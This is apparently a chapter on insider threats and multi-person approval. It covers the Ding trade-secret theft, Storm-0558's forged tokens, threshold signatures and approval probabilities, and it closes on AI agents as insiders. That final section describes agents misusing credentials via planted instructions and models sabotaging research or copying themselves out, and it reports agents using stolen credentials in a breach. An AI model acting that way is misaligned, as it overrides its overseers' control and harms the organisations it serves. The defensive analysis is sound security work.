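In late 2023 Ding travelled to Beijing to pitch his own start-up to investors. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, citing the indictment, reports that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google's entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December. The colleague said Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors identified the colleague as one of Ding's former interns.

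A badge scan shows only that someone brought the badge to the door. Google also had an alert for anyone whose badge and network login appeared in different places. If Ding had logged in from Beijing while his badge was in California, the alert should have gone off. But if an employee stays offline, there is no login location to compare with the badge's. The indictment doesn't say whether the alert went off for Ding.

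Google first became suspicious because of another upload, on 2 December. On 8 December, one of the days when his badge showed him in the office, Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 earlier files.

Three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The Wire China describes a slide that named him as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build computing platforms of that size. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Its investigators also watched door camera footage, which showed another employee scanning his badge for him.

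More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google already had the network history and the footage, but didn't know what to look for until it received news from outside the company. Premise 4 requires someone to read the record, and here that happened too late to prevent the theft.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret counts stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years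 of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence already exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a brazen theft. Other courts have been much tougher. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice. A company can't rely on the threat of prison to keep its engineers honest, particularly if a competitor is offering them a lot of money.

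### Storm-0558's forged tokens

Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government, had no legitimate access to the accounts it broke into in 2023, so it impersonated people who did. The group read email belonging to officials at the US State and Commerce Departments, among others. TechTarget reports that 22 organisations were breached.

Storm-0558 had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. An email service treats anyone who presents a signed token as already logged in. With the key, the group could create and sign a token in an official's name without the official's password or second factor. Multi-factor authentication didn't stop the attack because it protects the login, which the attack skipped.

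The signatures on the tokens were mathematically valid, but two other checks should have stopped them. Lawfare explains that the key should have expired in March 2021 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's systems still accepted it in 2023, even for government email. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the official review board's finding that the key and the validation flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered this and guesses that it was by trial and error.

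The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft on 16 June, about a month after it began. The department was paying for Microsoft's most detailed logs and had written its own rules for searching them. The email service had accepted the forged tokens, but the activity in the accounts still looked wrong to someone who knew what was normal there.

A stolen signing key is much more dangerous than a stolen password because it lets the thief impersonate anyone. If someone stole the key of the hospital's login server, they could write a token with Dr Brandt as the subject and the letter agent as the actor, and the log would record their actions under Dr Brandt's name. Tying tokens to an agent's own key wouldn't help, because the forger would write their own public key into the token.

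The hospital could defend against forged tokens by having the login server keep a list of the tokens it issues. The records service could then reject any token that isn't on the list. This adds a query to each request, and the records service can't handle requests while the login server is down. These drawbacks may be acceptable for patients' records.

### False names

A stolen identity can fool an employer, as it allegedly fooled Microsoft's signing service in the Fox Tempest case. Suppose a remote applicant to Harrow uses the name and work history of a real engineer with a clean record. A background check would confirm the engineer's record. Harrow would then send the impostor a laptop and a security key, and no login check would reveal the mistake.

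Evidence from outside the login system might expose the impostor. For example, a former manager might not recognise the face, or the real engineer might receive a tax form from a company they've never heard of. Harrow could look for such evidence itself by checking documents in person and contacting references through their employers, rather than on telephone numbers the applicant supplies.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five levels according to their access to protected models and critical systems. Vetting begins with basic checks and, at the top two levels, includes interviews with the candidate and verified references. Monitoring intensifies with each level, and some duties continue after a person leaves. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government security clearance. A company can't search intelligence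 files to find out who else is paying an applicant, and they leave open whether the scheme is enough without the government's help.

### Bribes and threats

An insider who is bribed or threatened still passes the identity checks. If a criminal pays Ines to sign a poisoned model, or threatens her family to make her do it, she uses her own key, types her own PIN and approves the release from her usual desk.

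Threats and bribes need somewhat different defences. Someone under threat wants help, so Harrow could give Ines a second PIN that appears to approve the release but secretly blocks it and alerts the security team. If she had taken a bribe, she would have no reason to use that PIN, so Harrow would have to look for other signs, such as an approval given without the usual tests.

Both attacks become less attractive if Ines can't approve anything alone. A criminal who knows that approval needs two signatures has to bribe or threaten two people, and either might go to the police.

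### Two signatures instead of one

The main defence against insider misuse is therefore to require several people to approve any action that could do serious harm. SL5 requires dual authorisation for critical operations on protected models. It also applies a two-person rule in the areas where staff handle protected information, even for people with the highest level of vetting.

For model releases, Harrow could give each of three approvers their own signing key and publish the three public keys. The hospital would accept a manifest only if at least two of the approvers had signed it. This is a 2-of-3 rule, an example of a t-of-n rule, which requires signatures from any t of n key holders.

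The two approvers should check the release separately. If Ines sends her colleague a file and says it is version 2.2, he may sign whatever she sends. He needs to get the release from the build system himself, compute its hash on his own computer and check that the tests were run on a file with that hash. His signature then protects against a last-minute swap or an untested release, but not against a backdoor hidden during training.

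The list of approvers needs the same protection as the releases. If one administrator can add names to it alone, they can add two fictitious colleagues and sign for both.

### Splitting one key

Some systems accept only one signature, so Harrow may need to split a single private key among the three approvers. A method called Shamir's secret sharing does this with a straight line. To share a secret number s so that any two people can recover it, Harrow picks a random slope a and computes

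f(x) = s + ax.

The first approver gets f(1), the second f(2) and the third f(3). If s is 42 and a is 15, their shares are 57, 72 and 87. The first and third approvers can work out that the slope is (87 − 57)/2 = 15, so the secret is 57 − 15 = 42. Someone who has only the 57 learns nothing, because every possible secret has a matching slope that gives a first share of 57. (Real systems use enormous numbers and take remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every secret equally consistent with a single share.) For a 3-of-5 rule, Harrow would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

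The method has a weak moment. When two approvers combine their shares, the whole key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this because the holders never combine their shares. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the signature on a file m is essentially

H(m)^d mod N,

where d is the private key and N is part of the public key. If d = d₁ + d₂, one holder can compute H(m)^(d₁) and the other H(m)^(d₂). Multiplying the results gives

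H(m)^(d₁) × H(m)^(d₂) = H(m)^(d₁ + d₂) = H(m)^d,

which is the ordinary signature. Neither holder has learned the other's part. This simple version needs both holders, and a 2-of-3 version requires more complicated mathematics.

With a threshold signature, the hospital doesn't have to change its software, because it receives one signature and checks it with one public key. But the hospital can't tell which two approvers took part, so Harrow would have to record that itself. Separate keys show who signed, and Harrow can remove a dishonest approver by taking one key off the list.

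Neither method suits every key. Ines and her colleagues can meet once a month to sign a release, but a login server like Microsoft's may sign thousands of tokens a minute, so its key holders would have to be separate machines that sign automatically. A thief would then need to break into two of them to steal the key, but someone who fooled the login process could still get both machines to sign.

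### What the numbers promise

Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their key in a given year, and these chances are independent. A 2-of-3 rule fails if exactly two or all three are compromised:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. If only one approver existed, the chance would be 1%. If there were three and each could sign alone, it would be almost 3%, because an attacker could choose whichever was easiest to compromise. Companies that appoint extra approvers for convenience, without also requiring a second signature, make themselves less safe.

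The calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose one help desk resets logins for all three approvers, and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker persuades it to reset two of them. The total risk becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0053,

or 0.53%, nearly 18 times as high. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the help desk, so adding a fourth and fifth approver would do little good unless Harrow fixed it. Harrow could require the other two approvers to confirm each reset, or send each approver to a different support team.

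Other shared weaknesses have the same effect. All three may use laptops that one administrator can control remotely, or they may report to the same manager, who can pressure them to sign before a deadline.

Collusion also breaks independence, because one dishonest approver can recruit another. Suppose the recruiter asks both colleagues, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which raises the total risk to about 0.59%, still below the 1% for a single approver. This estimate may also be too high, because the recruiter, unlike someone who could sign alone, has to tell other people. There is an 81% chance that both colleagues refuse, and either could report the request.

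These probabilities are invented. Nobody has good figures for how often people in such jobs turn dishonest, and the 1% could be far too high or too low. The comparison between rules is more useful than any individual number.

### Absent approvers

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a release for honest reasons too. If each approver is unavailable on 10% of working days, again independently, the rules compare as follows:

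| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that nobody can sign on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

A 2-of-3 rule is both safer and more available than a single approver. Requiring all three is safest in theory, but it would block all releases on more than a quarter of working days. A 3-of-5 rule is safer and more available than 2-of-3, but Harrow has to vet and train five people, and three of them have to spend time on every release. Actual availability would be lower in August or during a flu outbreak, when several people are away at once.

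Delay can be dangerous if Harrow needs to release an urgent security fix. Harrow could let one person withdraw a model but require two to approve a new one, because mistakenly stopping a model is usually easier to repair than mistakenly approving one. With medical software, though, this would let one angry employee interrupt patients' care, so the hospital might want two signatures for a withdrawal as well.

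Carlson suggests that access to critical AI technology could require the consent of two-thirds, or even all, of the people who had signed a set of principles such as the Asilomar AI Principles, a voluntary code for AI research. According to her paper, 1,273 AI researchers and engineers had signed the Asilomar principles. If each were available 99% of the time, all of them would be available at once about three times in a million. A two-thirds rule would require 849 people to consent to every decision. A large group is hard to corrupt, but it would be too slow for routine approvals, and most members would probably never read what they approved.

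Inconvenience also tempts people to cheat. An approver leaving for two weeks may hand over a security key and PIN so that colleagues aren't stuck, much as Ding left his badge with someone. One person holding two keys can then satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone, while the log shows two names. Harrow can reduce the temptation by appointing enough approvers to cover holidays. It could also require a fingerprint instead of a PIN, because a colleague can't supply the approver's fingerprint.

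### Work that nobody else approves

Multi-person approval works for rare decisions, but most of an engineer's access is routine. Ding opened confidential documents as part of his job, and Google couldn't have asked a colleague to approve each one. Google could have required a second person's approval for uploads to personal accounts, which few engineers need to make. Ding might then have photographed his screen, though copying 2,000 pages that way is slow and easy to notice.

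Model weights are easier to protect than documents because they are so large. SL5 places a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold protected weights, so that a thief can't extract them even if every other defence fails. If the limit were one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to extract, while a gigabyte of design documents would take just over two hours. The limit would therefore do almost nothing to stop an insider like Ding, who took the knowledge of how to build the data centre.

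### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with its own credentials is also an insider, and it may misuse them because of a planted instruction or a fault in its training. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say that defences against hostile states would help, but their draft doesn't yet contain measures specifically for misaligned AI. In the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, so a company has to expect agents to impersonate others as well as misuse their own access. Some remedies for human insiders, such as reference checks and prison sentences, can't be applied to agents. Multi-person approval can, provided the approvers are really different. If Harrow replaced all three approvers with copies of one model, a single planted instruction might persuade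 every copy, and the chance of failure could rise from 0.03% back to 1%, the same as with a single approver. Mixing models from different developers would help, but they may have learned from much of the same text and share some of the same weaknesses. At least one of the required signatures should therefore come from a person, using a key that no agent can reach.
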